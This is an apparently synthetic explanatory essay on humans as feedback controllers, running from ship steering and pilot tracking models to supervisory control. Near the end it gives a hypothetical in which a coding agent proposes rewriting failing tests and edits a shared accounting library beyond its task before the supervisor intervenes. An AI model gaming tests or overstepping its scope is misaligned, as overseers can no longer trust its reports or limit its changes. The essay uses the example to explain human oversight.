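# The Human Supervisor as Controller: Feedback, Monitoring and the Limits of Operators of Automated Systems and AI Agents

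## What does it mean to treat a person as a controller?

In engineering, a controller is anything that compares the state of a process with a desired state and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat and a driver keeping a car in its lane are both controllers. Engineers and psychologists have described people at machines this way since the 1940s. They started with gunners and pilots who steered by hand, then turned to operators of aircraft and chemical plants that mostly run themselves, and lately to people who oversee software that carries out long tasks on its own. The description is useful because an engineer who knows what a person sees, how strongly they react and after what delay can calculate whether the person and machine together will settle or oscillate more and more widely.

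### The loop

A helmsman has orders to steer a heading of 090°, which is the reference. He reads 094° on the compass, which is his observation. The error is the reference minus the observation, here −4°. He turns the wheel to the left, which is his action. The ship, including its rudder, is the controlled process, and the wind and waves that push it off its heading are disturbances. As the ship turns, the helmsman reads the compass again. This is a feedback loop because he observes the effect of each action and uses it to choose the next. "Error" here means a difference from the reference and doesn't imply a mistake, so even an excellent helmsman corrects errors throughout his watch.

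Wiener (1948) defined feedback in the same way in *Cybernetics*. The difference between the wanted motion and the actual one becomes a new input, which brings the actual motion closer to the wanted one. This is negative feedback, because the correction opposes the error, whereas in positive feedback the correction adds to the error. Beginners steering a small boat with a tiller often create positive feedback. Pushing the tiller left turns the boat right, and a beginner who gets this backwards drives the bow further off course with every correction.

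Two quantities decide how a negative loop behaves. Gain is how strongly the controller acts on an error of a given size, and delay is the time between an event and the response to it. Take a much simplified ship on which each correction turns the bow back by K times the error that the helmsman last read, so that

e(n+1) = e(n) − K·e(n).

With K = 0.5, an error of 10° shrinks to 5°, then 2.5°. With K = 1.5, the bow swings past the course each time, but by less and less (10°, −5°, 2.5°). Above K = 2, every swing is wider than the one before. Now suppose the helmsman's reading is always one step old, so that he subtracts K·e(n−1). If the ship has been 10° off for two readings, a gain of 1.5, which was safe without the delay, produces errors of 10°, −5°, −20°, −12.5°, 17.5°, 36°. The delay lowers the highest safe gain from 2 to 1, even though the helmsman's effort and eyesight are unchanged.

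Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) explain in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that poorly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. For example, if a steering correction arrives half a swing late, it pushes a ship's bow further in the direction it is already moving. Engineers call the resulting oscillation hunting.

Feedback makes a system's response depend much less on the details of the process. In Wiener's notation, a machine that multiplies its input by A, after subtracting λ times its output from that input, has the overall response A/(1 + λA). If λ is 1 and A doubles from 10 to 20, the response rises only from 0.91 to 0.95, whereas without feedback it would double. This is why a helmsman can steer both a loaded ship and an empty one without first calculating the difference.

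Stability also depends on what the error acts on. Wiener analysed a ship that steers itself by gyrocompass. If the error sets the speed at which the rudder turns, the rudder keeps turning for as long as the ship is off course, and it reaches its greatest angle just as the ship returns to the right heading. He found that no amount of feedback from the compass stabilises that design. If the error sets the angle of the rudder instead, the ship settles, and in his simplified equations it does so at any gain. The automatic steering gear of his day used a second loop to hold the rudder at an angle proportional to the course error, while the compass loop controlled the course. Nearly every system that a person supervises has a similar fast loop inside a slower one.

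### Acting before the error shows

Feedback corrects an error only after it appears. Feedforward acts on a disturbance before it produces an error, as when a good helmsman sees a squall coming and turns the rudder slightly before the bow moves. This avoids the delay, but the helmsman must know how hard the squall will push and how the ship will respond. If he has misjudged either, he cannot detect the mistake through feedforward alone.

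Wiener compared feedback with what he called compensation, a close relative of feedforward in which a device corrects in advance for the known characteristics of the machine it drives. He regarded the two as partial competitors but expected designers to combine them. Compensation is more useful the more constant the machine's characteristics are, while feedback tolerates changes in them. People also combine the two, as in Wiener's example of a duck hunter who reduces the distance between the gun and the place where the duck is going to be.

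Some actions are too quick to correct once they have begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a snake striking at a frog. The strike is probably over before nerve impulses could travel from the snake's eye to its brain and out to its muscles, so its success depends on the initial aim. The same is true of a person whose action takes effect before they can see its result.

### What the helmsman can see and change

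A control loop can fail even when gain and delay are right, because the controller cannot see the state that matters or cannot change it. In control theory, a process is observable if its inputs and outputs over some period of time are enough to work out its state. It is controllable if some series of inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. For a person at work, it is enough to ask more loosely whether they can work out the state that matters from what they see, and whether the actions open to them can bring about the state they want.

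Suppose the relevant state is the ship's heading and rate of turn. A compass makes both observable, since two readings a few seconds apart give the rate. A rate-of-turn indicator alone does not, because it reads zero whether the ship is steady at 090 or at 094. If the relevant state is the ship's position, even a perfect compass is not enough. A current can carry the ship sideways onto rocks while the compass still reads 090, and a helmsman who has only the compass will measure no error.

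A loss of controllability is different, because the controller may see the error exactly and still be unable to correct it. A rudder, for example, works only while water flows past it, so a helmsman cannot steer a ship that has lost its engine and its headway. Controllability can also be partly lost. In a cross-current, a helmsman with only a rudder can keep the bow pointing at 090 or angle it into the current to keep the ship on a line running due east, but he cannot do both.

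Wiener's best illustration of observability is a railway signalman who sets distant switches and signals with levers. A switch may have frozen, or snow may have bent a signal arm, and the position of the lever won't show either problem. Each switch and signal therefore has a telltale in the tower that shows its actual state. The telltale can't thaw a frozen switch, but it lets the signalman know that he has lost control of it. He must act on what the telltales show rather than on his memory of what he ordered.

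Sometimes a person has to act to observe. A driver on an icy road makes quick movements of the steering wheel, too small to start a serious skid, and feels from the car's response how slippery the surface is. Wiener called this informative feedback. It works only if the response to a small test predicts reasonably well the response to a large manoeuvre.

### From gun-laying to cybernetics

Machines for steering ships existed well before any theory of the person steering. Bissell's history of automatic control traces servomechanisms (powered devices that follow a commanded position) to nineteenth-century ship steering and credits Nicolas Minorsky with a theoretical analysis of ship control in the 1920s. Analyzing the human operator seemed much harder. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes two British researchers, Crowley and Skan, who judged before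 the Second World War that mathematical study of piloted flight was almost impossible. They reasoned that a pilot changes his methods to suit each aircraft, so a law found on one aircraft might not hold on another. McRuer and Krendel thought the lack of a theory of feedback was the greater obstacle. By the early 1940s engineers had such a theory, and armies had guns that worked only with a person in the control loop.

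Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer at the British firm Metropolitan-Vickers, lectured in 1942 on the firm's methods for designing gun controls, according to *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain*. He also tested men aiming a power-driven gun to find the law that related the gunner's movements to the error in his aim. McRuer and Krendel report that he hoped this law would be roughly linear, meaning that twice the error brings twice the response and that responses to separate errors add up. The existing mathematics of servomechanisms would then apply to the gunner as well. He treated whatever the linear law failed to predict as a separate "remnant".

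Gaines (1969), in *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, notes that Tustin allowed for jumps and haphazard fluctuations in the gunner's behaviour, and proposed in 1947 only that an "appropriate linear law" might describe the main part of it. Tustin could therefore be right for a gun designer's purposes even if nothing inside the gunner resembled a servomechanism. Researchers later measured how much of an operator's behaviour a linear law could describe, mostly by studying pilots.

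Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, died in 1945, and his two papers on the "Theory of the Human Operator in Control Systems" were published in 1947 and 1948. In the first, as Gaines describes it, Craik found that a person following a target makes "intermittent corrections" consisting of "ballistic movements", each of which cannot be adjusted once it has begun. In the subtitle of the second, "Man as an Element in a Control System", the operator is one of the components that an engineer must account for.

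Craik's and Tustin's accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gaines shows a record of a person tracking a slow, smooth wave, in which the hand moves in steps where a linear device would have moved smoothly. But when the machine responds quickly, most of the energy in the record lies at the wave's frequency, so a linear law describes most of the movement. When the machine is sluggish, the steps grow until the smooth part accounts for only a minority of the energy.

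In America the idea came out of work on anti-aircraft fire. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces a 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow to an attempt by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The paper, written with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, is about purpose. Philosophers had distrusted the notion because it seemed to need a cause that comes later than its effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues avoided this difficulty by calling behaviour "teleological", in their restricted sense, when the difference between the present state and the goal controls it. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement is orderly but has no final state to reach. They concluded that the same analysis, of inputs and outputs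 alone, works for both machines and living things.

Their evidence was mostly analogy, with one striking case. Wiener recounts that he and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any disorder makes patients overshoot and swing uncontrollably when they reach for something, as a machine with excessive feedback does. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum. *Cybernetics* also describes a patient whose feedback is missing rather than excessive. He has tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis, and must watch his legs to walk because he can't sense where they are. Wiener and Bigelow asked about the tremor before they knew it existed, which gives the analogy some support. But similar failures are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and the 1943 paper only suggests what the cerebellum might do.

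By 1948 Wiener had gone further, claiming that control and communication are a single subject in both animals and machines, because every loop depends on messages about how far the action has got. He named the subject after the Greek word for steersman. He also pointed out that human gun-pointers were an essential part of the fire-control system, so designers had to know the gun-pointers' characteristics mathematically. *The Ratio Club*, by Husbands and Holland, describes a strong and independent British tradition, and a London dining club founded in 1949 for people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". One member was the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whose work bears on how much a controller has to be able to do.

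### Three places for a person

All these accounts take the reference as given, whether it is the gunner's target or the helmsman's heading of 090. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, makes the same observation about early analysts of people and machines, who were content to assume the system's goals. That became harder as computers took over direct control. He lists six stages of development, from an operator controlling a task by hand to one person in charge of several machines, each with its own sensors and computer. He expects that people will be left with planning and setting goals.

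A helmsman steering a ship acts within the control loop. An officer of the watch who switches on the autopilot exercises supervisory control: she sets the course, watches the compass and the sea, and takes back the wheel if she must. The engineer designed the loop before the voyage, choosing the autopilot's gain, the instruments on the bridge and the way to disconnect the autopilot. Those choices determine much of what the officer can observe and control. Acting, supervising and designing are different kinds of work, though one person may do more than one of them, and the officer may go from supervising to steering within seconds.

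An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The agent observes the state of its task, such as the contents of a file, acts on it, and uses the result to choose its next action. A person who used to edit the file by hand and now gives the job to an agent and watches has moved from the helmsman's role to the officer's.

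## How well can a person steer a machine by hand, and what does delay do?

Experiments after the war showed that the pilot's adaptability, which had discouraged Crowley and Skan, follows a rule. People who steer by hand adjust to each machine so that the person and machine together behave in nearly the same way, whatever the machine is. Engineers can use this rule to calculate how strongly a person can correct errors before the system begins to oscillate, and how much each fraction of a second of delay lowers that limit.

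### The tracking experiment

In the standard experiment, a person watches a fixed line and a moving spot on a screen. The distance between them is the error. A disturbing signal keeps driving the spot off the line, and the person uses a stick to bring it back. The stick moves the spot through a simulated machine, which may respond at once or sluggishly. Engineers call this compensatory tracking, because the person sees only the difference between the target and the machine's output and can only compensate for it.

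The disturbing signal has to look random, because a person who recognised a pattern would anticipate the next movement and stop relying on the error. Experimenters therefore often add several sine waves together (ten, in one widely used version). The sum looks like noise to the person, but the experimenter knows exactly which frequencies it contains. If the machine is linear, any stick movement at other frequencies must come from the person.

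McRuer and Krendel show recordings of a professional instructor pilot controlling several simulated machines with a stiff stick held between thumb and forefinger. On a rate-controlled machine, the stick sets how fast the output moves, much as the angle of a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading changes. On an acceleration-controlled machine, the stick sets how fast that speed changes. For example, a spacecraft with nothing to damp its rotation keeps turning after the pilot lets go, so he must push the other way before it reaches the orientation he wants. On a mildly unstable machine, an uncorrected error grows, and in this experiment it would have doubled about every third of a second.

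McRuer and Krendel worked out what the pilot was doing by sliding the trace of the stick along the trace of the error, or of some simple function of the error, until the two matched. The distance they slid it is the pilot's effective delay.

| Simulated machine | What the pilot's stick followed | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-controlled | The error | 0.14 s |
| Rate-controlled, with a lag of a third of a second | The error plus its rate of change | 0.16 s |
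| Acceleration-controlled | The rate of change of the error | 0.43 s |
| Mildly unstable | The error | 0.07 s |
| Mildly unstable, with a lag of a third of a second | The error plus its rate of change | 0.20 s |

The delay tripled on the acceleration-controlled machine because the pilot had to anticipate the error by responding to how fast it was changing, which engineers call generating lead. Generating lead also made his movements less regular, and pilots give poor ratings to aircraft that demand much of it. On a machine one step more sluggish, he would have to respond to the acceleration of the error. McRuer and Krendel say this adds more than half a second of delay, and that people find it extremely difficult and cannot keep it up for long.

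The 0.07 s figure is an effective delay: the sum of the pure delays and sluggishness in the eyes, nerves and muscles, minus any quick anticipation the person supplies. It can therefore be shorter than the time a person takes to respond to a flash of light. These results come from one man, and McRuer and Krendel matched them by eye. In data they reproduce from more formal measurements, the delays are about 0.18 s for rate control, 0.33 s for acceleration control and 0.13 s for the unstable machine. These delays fall in the same order but differ less from one another.

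### One law for many machines

Engineers describe each part of a loop by its transfer function, a formula for what that part does to a signal. In this notation, dividing by s means accumulating a signal over time, and multiplying by s means taking its rate of change. The factor e^(−τs) delays the signal by τ seconds, where e is the constant equal to about 2.718, not the error.

A rate-controlled machine adds up the stick's deflection over time, so its transfer function is Yc = Kc/s, where Kc is its sensitivity. The pilot on that machine moved the stick in proportion to the error, with a gain Kp and a delay τ, so the pilot's transfer function is Yp = Kp·e^(−τs). Multiplying the two gives the transfer function of pilot and machine together, Kp·Kc·e^(−τs)/s.

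An acceleration-controlled machine accumulates twice, so Yc = Kc/s². Here the pilot followed the rate of change of the error, so Yp = Kp·s·e^(−τs). His s cancels one of the machine's, and the product is again Kp·Kc·e^(−τs)/s. He had changed his behaviour by exactly what was needed to keep the combination the same. McRuer and Krendel call the result the crossover model:

Yp·Yc = ωc·e^(−τs)/s

Yp is the person, Yc is the machine, τ is the effective delay and ωc is the crossover frequency, which measures the combined gain of person and machine. The output moves towards the target at a speed equal to ωc times the error shown on the screen τ seconds earlier. If ωc is 4 per second and that error was 10°, the output moves at 40° per second.

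ωc is a frequency, measured in radians per second (about 6.3 radians per second equals one full cycle per second). The loop corrects strongly when the target moves slowly compared with ωc, so the output stays close to the target, but its corrections have almost no effect when the target oscillates much faster than ωc.

If an experimenter makes the machine twice as sensitive, a practised person halves their own gain, so ωc stays the same. With training, ωc rises and τ falls until both settle. McRuer and Krendel found the same form near the crossover frequency in most of the data that many laboratories had collected over three decades. This form describes the size of people's responses better than their timing, and it becomes inaccurate at frequencies far from ωc. For an unstable machine, the s in the denominator changes slightly, and the change matters a good deal when the delay is long.

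### The stability limit

The crossover model shows how strongly a person can respond before the loop goes unstable. Suppose the target stays still and some bump has left an error x. The output moves to reduce the error at a speed of ωc times the old error, so

dx/dt = −ωc·x(t − τ).

On the boundary between stability and instability, the error swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. Such a swing has the form x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω is its frequency. The left side of the equation is then −ω·sin(ωt), and the right side is −ωc·cos(ωt − ωτ). For the two to be equal at every moment,

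ω·sin(ωt) = ωc·cos(ωt − ωτ).

A cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, is a sine. The two sides therefore match when ωτ = π/2 and ω = ωc, which gives the limit

τ·ωc = π/2 ≈ 1.57.

Below this value swings die away, and above it each swing is larger than the last. At the limit, corrections arrive half a swing late, like the late steering correction on the ship. The machine causes a quarter of a swing of this lag, because it needs time to accumulate the corrections, and the delay causes the other quarter. The period of the swing at the limit is therefore four times the delay.

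With the instructor pilot's delay of 0.14 s on the rate-controlled machine, ωc can be at most 1.57/0.14, or about 11 radians per second. If the picture on the screen arrives a second late, the total delay is 1.14 s and the limit falls to 1.57/1.14, or about 1.4 radians per second. At these limits, the pilot would correct a 10° error at 112° per second without the screen delay and at 14° per second with it. The screen delay reduces the strength with which he can safely respond by about seven-eighths, even though his eyes and hands are as quick as before.

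People keep ωc well below the limit. In the formal measurements, it was about 4.75 radians per second for rate control, or 54% of the limit for a delay of 0.18 s. For acceleration control it was 3.25, or 68% of the limit for a delay of 0.33 s. This smaller margin fits the instructor pilot's recordings, where his output on the acceleration-controlled machine had an almost regular wobble that was absent from the signal he was following.

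### When the pilot's corrections feed the swing

A pilot-induced oscillation is a swing that the pilot's own corrections keep going. McRuer and Krendel list a May 1957 report in which Douglas investigated one in its A4D-2 naval attack aircraft. The oscillation was in pitch, the nose-up and nose-down motion. They also list a 1961 NASA analysis of a sideways instability that the X-15 rocket plane and its pilot had produced together.

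Even a competent pilot can be caught in a pilot-induced oscillation, though the term may seem to blame him. An aircraft with a working damper, a device that resists rotation, can behave like a rate-controlled machine. If the damper fails, the aircraft behaves more like an acceleration-controlled one. A pilot who carries on as before will still push in proportion to the error. The aircraft now accumulates his corrections twice, which makes their effect half a swing late, and any delay makes it later still. In this idealised case the oscillation grows however gently he responds, and he can stop it only by changing to a response that anticipates the aircraft's motion. McRuer and Krendel wrote in 1974 that researchers did not yet fully understand how pilots decide to switch after an abrupt change in the aircraft.

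The linkage between the hand and the control surfaces can also contribute to these oscillations. McRuer and Krendel say that engineers often need a detailed model of the pilot's muscles and the stick to analyse the oscillations. Such a model can include bobweights, which make the stick heavier as the aircraft manoeuvres harder, and hysteresis, where the control surface's position depends on which way the stick last moved.

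### A late controller must act gently or wait

Acting gently keeps the loop stable but makes errors last longer. For a target that drifts slowly, McRuer and Krendel derive an approximation they call the "1/3 Law". The average squared error, as a fraction of the target's average squared movement, is (1/3)·(ωi/ωc)², where ωi is the highest frequency in the target's movement.

If a target's fastest component takes about 31 seconds to complete a full swing, ωi is 0.2. A person who works at 54% of the limit with a delay of 0.14 s has an ωc of about 6.1, so the typical error is about 2% of the target's typical movement. With a delay of 1.14 s, ωc falls to 0.75 and the typical error rises to about 15%.

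If the target moves quickly enough, a late correction can be worse than none. McRuer and Krendel report that people lower their gain sharply once the target's highest frequency comes near 80% of their usual crossover frequency. Their calculation supports this choice, because a higher gain would make the average error for such a target larger than with no response at all.

The other way to cope with delay is to wait between corrections. On the simplified ship of the first section, a reading one step old halved the helmsman's highest safe gain, because each correction responded to an error that his previous correction had already changed. If he corrects only at every second step, each reading includes the effect of his last correction, and the highest safe gain returns to 2. The drawback is that he makes half as many corrections.

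Operators discovered this when engineers began to plan remote control over distances long enough to delay the signal. *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* (Adams, 1961), a study for NASA, added a lag to a tracking task in which the fastest part of the target's movement repeated 16 times a minute, or about 1.7 radians per second. With a total delay of one second, the crossover model allows an ωc of at most 1.57 radians per second, so a person who reacted only to the error could not follow that movement. However, Adams used pursuit tracking, in which the person sees both the target and their own output and has some chance to anticipate.

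William Ferrell, a doctoral student of Sheridan's at MIT, studied remote manipulators, in which a mechanical hand copies the movements of an operator somewhere else. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) delayed the signal between operator and hand and gave people both simple and complex tasks. Most of them adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without instruction. They made a movement, or a short series of movements, without feedback, then waited to see the result. Ferrell used measurements made without delay to predict accurately how long a task would take with it.

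A later experiment with three people and a 3.5-second delay in the picture supported his finding that completion time rises linearly with the number of waits. If a task takes 20 seconds without delay and needs five waits, the delay adds at least 17.5 seconds. Waiting added the most time in the parts that required precise positioning. A person can cross most of a table in one blind movement, but fitting a peg into a hole takes several small corrections, each followed by a wait.

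Operators could wait because a manipulator stays where they leave it, but an unstable machine drifts away, so neither strategy is safe for controlling it. If an uncorrected error grows at a rate λ, it multiplies by about 2.7 every 1/λ seconds. A person who responds in proportion to the error must use a gain greater than λ, or the error will grow faster than the person corrects it. Once the delay exceeds 1/λ, any gain that high makes the control loop unstable. On the instructor pilot's unstable machine, λ was 2 per second, so the longest tolerable delay was half a second, and an extra second of delay on the display would have made control impossible.

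Researchers measure a person's delay by making a simulated machine more and more unstable until the person loses control. The effective delay is then 1/λ, where λ is the machine's instability at that point. McRuer and Krendel give a limiting λ of about 5.5 per second, which corresponds to a delay of 0.18 s. Laboratories have used this test to study the effects of heat, noise, fatigue, alcohol and other drugs.

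### Do people correct continuously?

The crossover model represents the hand as moving smoothly in response to the error, but Craik had observed that people make intermittent corrections. He suggested that each movement is followed by a short refractory period during which the person cannot begin another.

If people sampled the error at regular intervals, their movements would contain extra energy at frequencies set by the sampling rate. McRuer and Krendel looked for such peaks in the part of the movement that the linear law doesn't explain, but found a smooth spread. This is good evidence against a regular internal clock, but it doesn't rule out corrections at irregular intervals, since, as they note, a varying sampling rate could produce the same result. They did see some direct evidence of separate movements on acceleration-controlled machines, where people moved the stick in pulses and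 held it to one side or the other more often than in the middle.

Experimenters in the early 1990s tested Craik's explanation with a joystick and a screen. When they hid the marker that showed the joystick's position, people tracked the target more smoothly. Their movements lost much of their energy between 0.5 and 1.8 cycles per second, which suggests that the steps come from people correcting errors they see. But people who saw their own marker and had to follow a target from memory still moved in steps, so the steps don't require a visible error.

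The experimenters also measured how large the error was when each correction began. With slow targets, people seemed to ignore errors smaller than about 0.8° of visual angle, a little less than the width of a finger at arm's length. With faster targets, the errors were larger when corrections began, and their upper bound was close to what a refractory period of about 170 milliseconds would produce. A feedback loop that ignores small errors could account for both results without any timing mechanism. Craik seems to have been right that people move in steps, but they may do so only because they wait until an error is large enough to correct.

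Pilots do this on a longer timescale too. McRuer and Krendel write that in many flying tasks, the pilot leaves the controls alone until the aircraft has strayed further than he considers acceptable. Averaged over time, he looks like a controller with a very low gain. An engineer who applies the crossover model to such a pilot will overestimate how tightly the pilot steers.

### Predicting across the delay

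The crossover model suits tasks in which a person corrects one error with one stick. A pilot hovering an aircraft has to manage position, speed and pitch together, and engineers who extended the model to such tasks had to guess which signals the pilot was using and in which order. In 1970, Kleinman, Baron and Levison published a different approach, the optimal control model. They assumed that a well-trained and well-motivated person performs as well as human limitations allow, and calculated what that performance would be.

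*Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory* (Kleinman and Baron, 1971) sets out the calculation in full. The modelled person sees each displayed quantity and its rate of change, but late and with random errors. The person estimates what the machine was doing at that earlier moment by combining the noisy observation with knowledge of how the machine behaves, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Engineers call this step a Kalman filter. The person then uses the same knowledge to predict what the machine is doing now, and chooses an action, which the hand carries out with some further randomness and lag.

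The chosen action is the one that gives the lowest average cost, and for a simple tracking task the cost is

J = average of (q·error² + r·control² + g·(rate of change of control)²).

The weights q, r and g express how much the person minds errors, large stick movements and sudden stick movements, respectively. A pilot who dislikes sudden movements has a high g and responds more slowly.

Kleinman and Baron compared the model with measurements of people controlling position-, rate- and acceleration-controlled machines, and described the agreement as remarkable. The model's weights and amounts of noise are adjustable, however, which makes the agreement less impressive. They accept that in complicated tasks an engineer may have to find the weights by fitting the model to data or by questioning the pilot. They also had to add noise in the hand, which they had no direct way to measure at the time,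 because without it the modelled person knew their own actions exactly and could sometimes work out the state of the machine perfectly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II*, lecture slides from 2011, credits the model with allowing for imperfect attention but prominently warns about using it to make predictions.

In the model, a skilled person can overcome part of a delay by prediction. Someone who knows how the machine responds and remembers what they have just done can work out roughly where it is now from a picture that is a second old, so they needn't respond as cautiously as the crossover model requires. But they cannot know about a gust that struck during that second. If random pushes accumulate independently, the average squared error they cause grows in proportion to the delay. Even for a perfect predictor, an increase from 0.14 s to 1.14 s multiplies the average squared error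 by about 8 and the typical error by about 2.9. A person who misunderstands how the machine responds will do worse, because they will confidently make wrong predictions.

### How far the formula reaches

McRuer and Krendel say their model holds only if the target looks random and keeps the same character throughout, the machine does not change, and the person's behaviour is steady when averaged over at least 5 to 10 seconds. The people in the experiments were highly motivated, well-trained men who gave the task their full attention, and McRuer and Krendel regard the results as close to the best that pilots can do. Tired or distracted people will have longer delays and lower gains. The model also excludes many emergencies, because the machine changes during them.

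Even under good conditions, the model doesn't explain all of a person's response, and the unexplained part is Tustin's remnant. McRuer and Krendel argue that most of it comes from random variation in the person's own gain and delay from moment to moment, and that it is irreducible. They admit that assigning the variation to the delay is somewhat arbitrary. Treating the remnant as random is enough to calculate the average error, but it doesn't explain why a trained person responds differently to the same error twice. The remnant is larger on machines that demand anticipation, so the model is worst at predicting individual movements on the machines that are hardest to steer.

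The stability limit can't be applied as a number to a person who reviews the separate actions of an AI agent. The reviewer has no single, smoothly changing error to correct, the delay differs from one review to the next, and some actions can't be undone by an opposite correction. The relation between delay and strength of correction is still useful. If a reviewer tells an agent to make a large change and sends another instruction before seeing the result, the second instruction may correct a fault that no longer exists. Like Ferrell's operators, the reviewer can make smaller changes or wait to see what the last one did, provided that the agent isn't making things worse in the meantime.

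## What changes when the machine runs its own loop?

Ferrell's operators had to wait while each small correction travelled to the remote hand and its result travelled back. Continuous steering becomes almost useless over the distance to the Moon, because a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. Adding that to the instructor pilot's 0.14 s delay lowers his highest stable ωc from about 11 radians per second to less than 0.6.

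Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed that a computer beside the manipulator make small corrections and limited decisions while a person on Earth supervised it. The radio delay then lies between the person and the computer, so the computer can close the hand on a rock without waiting for Earth. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, notes that several speakers had already called for something like this at seminars in 1964.

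### What counts as supervisory control?

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control in a strict sense and a broader one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors (the motors, valves or other parts that act on the process). The broader sense also covers a computer that turns a command into detailed actions, or raw data into a summary, without immediate feedback from the process.

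*Superman*, by Brooks and Sheridan, describes a system of the same name that could control a mechanical arm, of the kind used for underwater work, with or without feedback from the task. An operator could record a path and have the computer replay it, which needs no such feedback. He could also program the arm to take a nut off a bolt. The hand gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the arm measured more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread and the program turned it again. If the force was lower, the nut was free and the program ended. The operator didn't need to know how many turns the nut would take, so the program could handle a bolt that was longer than expected, where a replayed path could fail. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the two kinds of automation may look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer.

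Early experiments mostly favoured supervision, but the size of its advantage depended on the form of control it was compared with. McCandlish had three friends use knobs to move a pair of fingers on a computer screen, pick up a block and place it in a hole. For the steps that needed precision, they could also call on automatic routines to grip and lift the block, search for the hole, and lower and release the block. His results suggested that the routines had some advantages when direct control was difficult. At the Stanford Research Institute, Hill and Bliss found that supervision helped both with a 3-second delay and without one. Brooks and Sheridan found that supervisory control improved on every form of manual control they tried except one, in which the remote arm copied the operator's movements and he felt the forces on it. So supervision can help even at close range, but it helps less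 when the operator already has good feedback and a natural way to act.

### The supervisor's five functions

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into planning and instructing before the machine runs, monitoring and intervening while it runs, and learning afterward.

Planning means choosing subgoals and deciding what the computer should do and when to shut it down. Sheridan and Hennessy thought people were far better than computers at planning in unusual circumstances, partly because engineers could not write down equations for the process or a precise measure of good performance.

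Instructing means putting the plan into a form the computer can carry out. A switch with two positions leaves little room for misunderstanding, but McCandlish quotes the paradox that the closer the machine's input language comes to ordinary speech, the harder the person must work to fit what they want to what the machine can do.

While the machine runs, the supervisor monitors it and makes small adjustments that don't interrupt it, such as raising the temperature that an automatic controller maintains. Moray's *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (1980) describes normal supervision as essentially a search task. The supervisor scans many readings for one outside its tolerance and has little else to do until one appears.

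Intervening means interrupting the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to act by hand. The supervisor then becomes an active controller again, perhaps with less skill and awareness than someone who had been in control throughout. SUPERMAN's operator could take over by pulling on the control arm, but by then his arm and the remote one were often in different positions, which had to match before he could steer. Some interventions are automatic. In a nuclear power plant, automatic safeguards respond to the most extreme faults, while the operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures.

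Afterwards the supervisor learns from what happened and plans the next run better. In *Automation*, Sheridan later added a sixth function, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. It is worth separating because a supervisor can see that something is wrong long before knowing what to do about it.

### Loops at different speeds

The machine runs a fast inner loop inside the person's slower outer loop. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish three cycles within the outer loop. Monitoring and adjusting follow each other with little delay. Going from intervening back to instructing takes longer, and going from learning back to planning takes longest, because the result may not appear until the next run.

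The inner loop corrects disturbances, but it can't correct a wrong reference. Suppose an undersea vehicle moves at half a metre per second and holds whatever heading its supervisor enters. She means to enter 080° but types 090°. The autopilot will hold 090° despite currents, and if she notices after two minutes, the vehicle will be about 10 metres from where it should be. She could reduce that distance by noticing sooner or running the vehicle more slowly, but a better autopilot would not reduce it.

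She also has to wait for the inner loop to settle before she changes the heading again, as Ferrell's operators waited to see the result of each movement.

The separation between loops also largely hides lower-level activity from the supervisor. This is efficient in normal operation, but according to Sheridan and Hennessy, it can make the state of the system very difficult to assess when something abnormal happens.

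### One task from start to finish

Suppose a programmer maintains the software for an online shop that charges customers a penny too much when they use a discount code. Her plan is to have the totals corrected today, with stored orders unchanged and the existing tests passing. She types this as an instruction to a coding agent and asks to see the agent's own plan before it changes anything.

The agent proposes to reproduce the error in the total, correct the rounding and update any tests that fail. The supervisor strikes out the last step, because an agent that is allowed to rewrite the tests can make them pass while the totals stay wrong. The agent now does some of the planning, and reviewing its plan has become part of her job.

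The agent then edits a file, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again, several times a minute. She takes no part in this inner loop, but she monitors it by reading the log as the agent works. When the agent starts writing a new rounding function, she makes an adjustment by telling it that the shop already has one, and the agent uses that instead.

A few minutes later the agent changes a library of currency functions that the accounting software also uses. All the tests pass, because none of them covers accounting. The error is now zero against the reference the agent is working to, but it has grown against what the programmer wants. She intervenes by stopping the agent and reversing the change to the library, then goes back to instructing by telling the agent to edit only the folder that handles orders.

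When the work is finished, she adds that limit to the standing instructions the agent reads before every task. Next time she will also ask for a list of files in the plan. These changes close the slowest cycle, from learning to planning, and she will only find out on later tasks whether they helped.

### How much does the machine do?

The programmer could have given the agent more freedom or less. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up a scale for such choices while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They didn't expect full autonomy undersea, and the levels were meant to provide some of its benefits. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce the condensed version that most later writers use in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. It is roughly as follows.

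| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
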